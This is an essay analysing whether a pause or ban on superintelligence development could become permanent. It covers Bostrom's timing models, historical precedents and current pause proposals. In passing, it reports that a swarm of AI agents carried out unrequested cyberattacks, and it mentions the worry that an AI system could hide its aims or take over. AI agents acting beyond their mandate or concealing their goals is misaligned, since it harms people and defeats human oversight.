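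Several other entries on the list make a permanent ban less likely. Developers might carry on in secret, move to less scrupulous countries, or work for the military under a national security exemption. These outcomes would be dangerous, but AI development would continue. Bostrom gives no probabilities, so the list doesn't show whether a pause is more likely to be evaded or to last too long.

### Why people might keep postponing

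In Bostrom's basic timing model, people who repeat the calculation every year still launch on schedule. In a footnote, he gives two reasons real decision-makers might not.

A pause could become permanent through hyperbolic discounting, in which people give much less weight to something that happens tomorrow rather than today, but only slightly less if it is delayed another day. Bostrom's example is someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. Suppose people give half weight to anything that isn't happening this year, and that they put the danger of a launch at 10 and its benefits, which come later, at 16. Launching this year looks like a mistake, because the danger counts for 10 and the benefits for only 8. Launching next year looks sensible, because the danger then counts for 5 and the benefits still count for 8. When next year arrives, they do the same calculation and put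 the launch off again.

A launch could also be postponed repeatedly without anyone being inconsistent. The people with influence over it are rarely very old or very sick, so they may personally gain by waiting for decades. By the time the date arrives, younger people have replaced them and have their own reasons to wait.

On Bostrom's own model, though, replacing the decision-makers would delay a launch but not prevent it. If the initial risk is 50% and safety progress cuts it by a tenth each year, the population as a whole would do best to wait about 9 years. If replacements kept the decision-makers' death rate at 0.5% a year, a fifth of the average, they would wait about 24 years. By then the risk would have fallen to about 4%, and even a fresh group of healthy decision-makers would choose to launch, whereas the swimmer could keep postponing indefinitely.

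Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, since a developer who hesitates can expect a rival to go ahead. He worries more about a world in which one dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion, decides when to launch.

### Three kinds of pause

Bostrom raises the same concern when he compares three ways to pause. In the mildest, a leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The competitor might agree to stop too if the evidence of danger were strong, but eventually others would reach the same point. Such a pause could easily be too short to help. Bostrom wrote in early 2026 that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was a matter of months.

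A government moratorium can last much longer. Bostrom thinks officials are less likely to leave one in place too long if they introduce it for practical reasons than if it follows a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. He described that stigma to Read in 2023. Governments could instead permit AGI once developers meet a safety standard. Bostrom considers this better in theory, but thinks the standard would be hard to write precisely enough.

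An international ban is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, because tight global enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue. Bostrom also fears that the enforcement system could grow into worldwide totalitarianism. Looser enforcement would reduce that danger, but it would leave the work to secret programmes and the least cooperative states. He sees more promise in limited deals, such as one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

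Competition between countries could make a ban much less likely to last. As an invented example, suppose a ban ends as soon as any country that can build advanced AI breaks it, and each such country has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year. If there is only one such country, the ban has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. If there are five, and they decide independently, the chance is 0.6%. If an enforcement body were strong enough to deter all five, their decisions would no longer be independent, and the ban could last about as long as it would with one country. Unfortunately, stopping a dangerous race would take the same strength.

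In 2026, Bostrom still saw competition as the stronger force. According to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he doubted that developers could voluntarily slow down under economic and competitive pressure. That doubt left him little reason to expect them to stop forever, unless governments took over the decision.

### What it would take to keep a ban in place

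In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith points out that frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which governments could control to enforce a pause. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but he writes on this subject in a personal capacity. Research on algorithms is much harder to monitor, and better algorithms make any computing power that escapes control more useful. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, then after ten years a hidden data centre could do what once required a data centre about a thousand times larger.

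A ban would have to become stricter over time to stay as effective. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". This objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a short pause. For a few years, inspectors could concentrate on chip factories and the largest data centres. To stop AI for centuries, they would eventually have to watch ordinary computers and the people who write programs for them.

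If a permanent ban would require a global regime to enforce it, it is less likely than it first appears, because nobody has built such a regime. It would also be worse than it appears, because a regime able to suppress a whole field of research everywhere, forever, might be an existential catastrophe even if superintelligence would have brought no benefits.

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, says a halt to AI is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry that it would to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, she argues, later generations are unlikely to forget about it. She also thinks people who worry about this overestimate present society's agency and underestimate future society's.

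Grace's argument is strong as long as later generations are free to change their minds. A ban with a 5% chance of ending each year has only a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. But if Bostrom's lock-in effect halved that yearly chance every decade, as the authorities got better at silencing opponents, the ban would have a 36% chance of never ending. Grace and Bostrom differ over whether a ban would get harder to end as it aged, so they can disagree about its permanence even if they agree about how it would begin. Mowshowitz, who doubted in 2023 that social attitudes lock in for the very long term, is closer to Grace.

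### What happened with other technologies

German nuclear power is the clearest case of a temporary halt becoming a lasting one. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government ordered a three-month moratorium and took its oldest reactors offline. That summer parliament voted to close all the reactors, and the last three shut in April 2023. This fits Bostrom's point about origins, since a powerful anti-nuclear movement had existed in Germany for decades. But the decision applied only to Germany, and China built dozens of reactors in the same period.

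After a referendum in 1980, Sweden's parliament resolved to close all the country's reactors by 2010, but in 2010 it voted to let companies replace old ones. Building reactors remained legal in the United States, yet nuclear capacity there has been roughly flat since 1990, partly because regulators kept tightening the requirements. The American case is a better model for Bostrom's de facto ban than the German one, because nobody had to decide on a ban.

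Restraint on genetically modified crops was also regional. European Union governments stopped approving new ones in 1998 and started again in 2004. European farmers still grow very few of them, so public hostility outlasted the formal halt. Meanwhile, farmers in the United States, Canada and Argentina planted them on a huge scale. Europeans could see what they were giving up and still chose to do without it, which is a reason to doubt that the benefits of AI would automatically end a ban.

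Human cloning is the closest example of a technology that has been restrained both worldwide and lastingly. Many countries have outlawed it, and nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a baby in the thirty years since the birth of Dolly the sheep. Yet the United States has no federal law against it, so legal prohibition can't be the whole explanation. Few people want a cloned child, and no country would become richer or more powerful by producing one. The incentives to build advanced AI are far greater.

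Biologists have also shown that a pause can end well. In 1974 they agreed to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February they met at Asilomar in California, drew up safety rules and allowed most of the work to resume. The group was small, and the people who wrote the conditions for restarting wanted to restart. A worldwide AI treaty would lack both advantages.

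The history of nuclear testing is less reassuring to people who fear a permanent ban. The moratorium that the nuclear powers began in 1958 collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. But the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space has lasted more than sixty years. It was easier to keep because the signatories could go on testing underground. Weaker AI might similarly make a ban on superintelligence easier to keep, because governments would have less reason to break it if they could get most of the economic and military benefits they wanted without superintelligence.

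A ban on superintelligence would have to be worldwide and permanent, and the countries that kept it would have to give up a great deal. None of these restraints met all three conditions. That counts against Bostrom's worry, but not decisively, because there are only a few cases and none of the governments involved had AI to help with enforcement.

### Whether the current proposals have an end

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The proposed ban could be lifted, but neither condition has a deadline. A few determined sceptics might prevent a consensus, especially if researchers could never rule out that an AI system was hiding its aims.

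Yudkowsky and Soares go further, proposing a treaty of unlimited duration that would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. Ending the treaty would therefore depend on human genetic engineering, which many governments already restrict.

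Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) describes the American senator's call for an immediate halt to advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied by asking "Pause to do what?" and argued that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely. A pause without a stated purpose could also become permanent, because nobody could tell when it had succeeded and its supporters could always ask for more time.

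Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. He argues that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still developing, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Experts could disagree about when security was good enough, but they could at least test it by trying to break in.

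Some proposals include a condition for ending the pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one company stops its frontier training and resumes if others don't follow. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and move staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. This resembles Bostrom's case of a leading developer using up its lead to pause, and the pause could become permanent only if every serious competitor joined and none ever left.

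Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks for less than the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to improve their models more slowly, and says explicitly that this does not mean halting training or technical progress. Anthropic would first give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Development would continue under this plan, so no one would have to persuade others to restart it.

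Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones. He compares learning from those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He has a commercial interest in slowing down without stopping, and he says his plan would preserve the developers' commercial advantage and the American lead.

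Amodei's change of position fits Bostrom's expectation that concern would rise with progress in AI. But it is weak evidence that concern will become excessive, because he responded to specific events and asked for a limited remedy.

### Whether development could restart

Even a pause meant to be temporary might do lasting damage to the industry if it frightened investors away, as wolajacy expects. wolajacy says progress looks exponential until one controls for spending, and cites the market's reaction to a crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia as proof that investors panic easily.

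The crisis began when Jensen Huang quit as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, reports that Nvidia's shares fell 23% in a week and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. The industry also relies more on debt than before. The European Central Bank found that most of the giant American cloud companies were spending more cash than they brought in, and it cited forecasts that the biggest technology firms could invest about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. Lenders who expect to be repaid from AI earnings might well withdraw if governments halted AI development.

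However, Nvidia's shares soared again as soon as the board reinstated Huang. Croucher also argues that AI can thrive even if many of the companies financing it falter. Funding for AI research also collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times.

Carlsmith identifies a more serious obstacle. He thinks an international system that can both halt AI progress ("red-lighting") and approve more of it ("green-lighting") is much harder to design than one that can only halt it. To approve a new model, rival countries would need safety tests they all trusted, which might require them to share algorithms and other secrets. Governments could postpone this problem by agreeing only to stop, but they would then have no procedure for restarting, and mutual suspicion could keep the halt in place even if everyone wanted it to end. This is probably the most realistic way for a pause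 to become very long, because it requires neither a stigma against AI nor a tyranny.

Carlsmith nevertheless wants governments to "build the brakes", meaning gain the ability to restrain AI if the evidence shows that safety requires it. He says that if opponents admit humanity might sometimes have to slow down to survive, then their plan for those cases is to die. He also takes the dangers of restraint seriously, above all that it could concentrate power or benefit authoritarian regimes. His case survives wolajacy's objection fairly well. Investors have much less to fear from a government that can stop AI development than from one that has already done so, and if a pause would be hard to reverse, that is a reason to use the brakes sparingly.

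Governments could also have a pause treaty expire on a fixed date unless its members renew it. Deadlock would then end the pause, whereas under a treaty that lasts until members agree to end it, deadlock would prolong the pause, possibly forever. But the expiry date might arrive before anyone knows how to build superintelligence safely.
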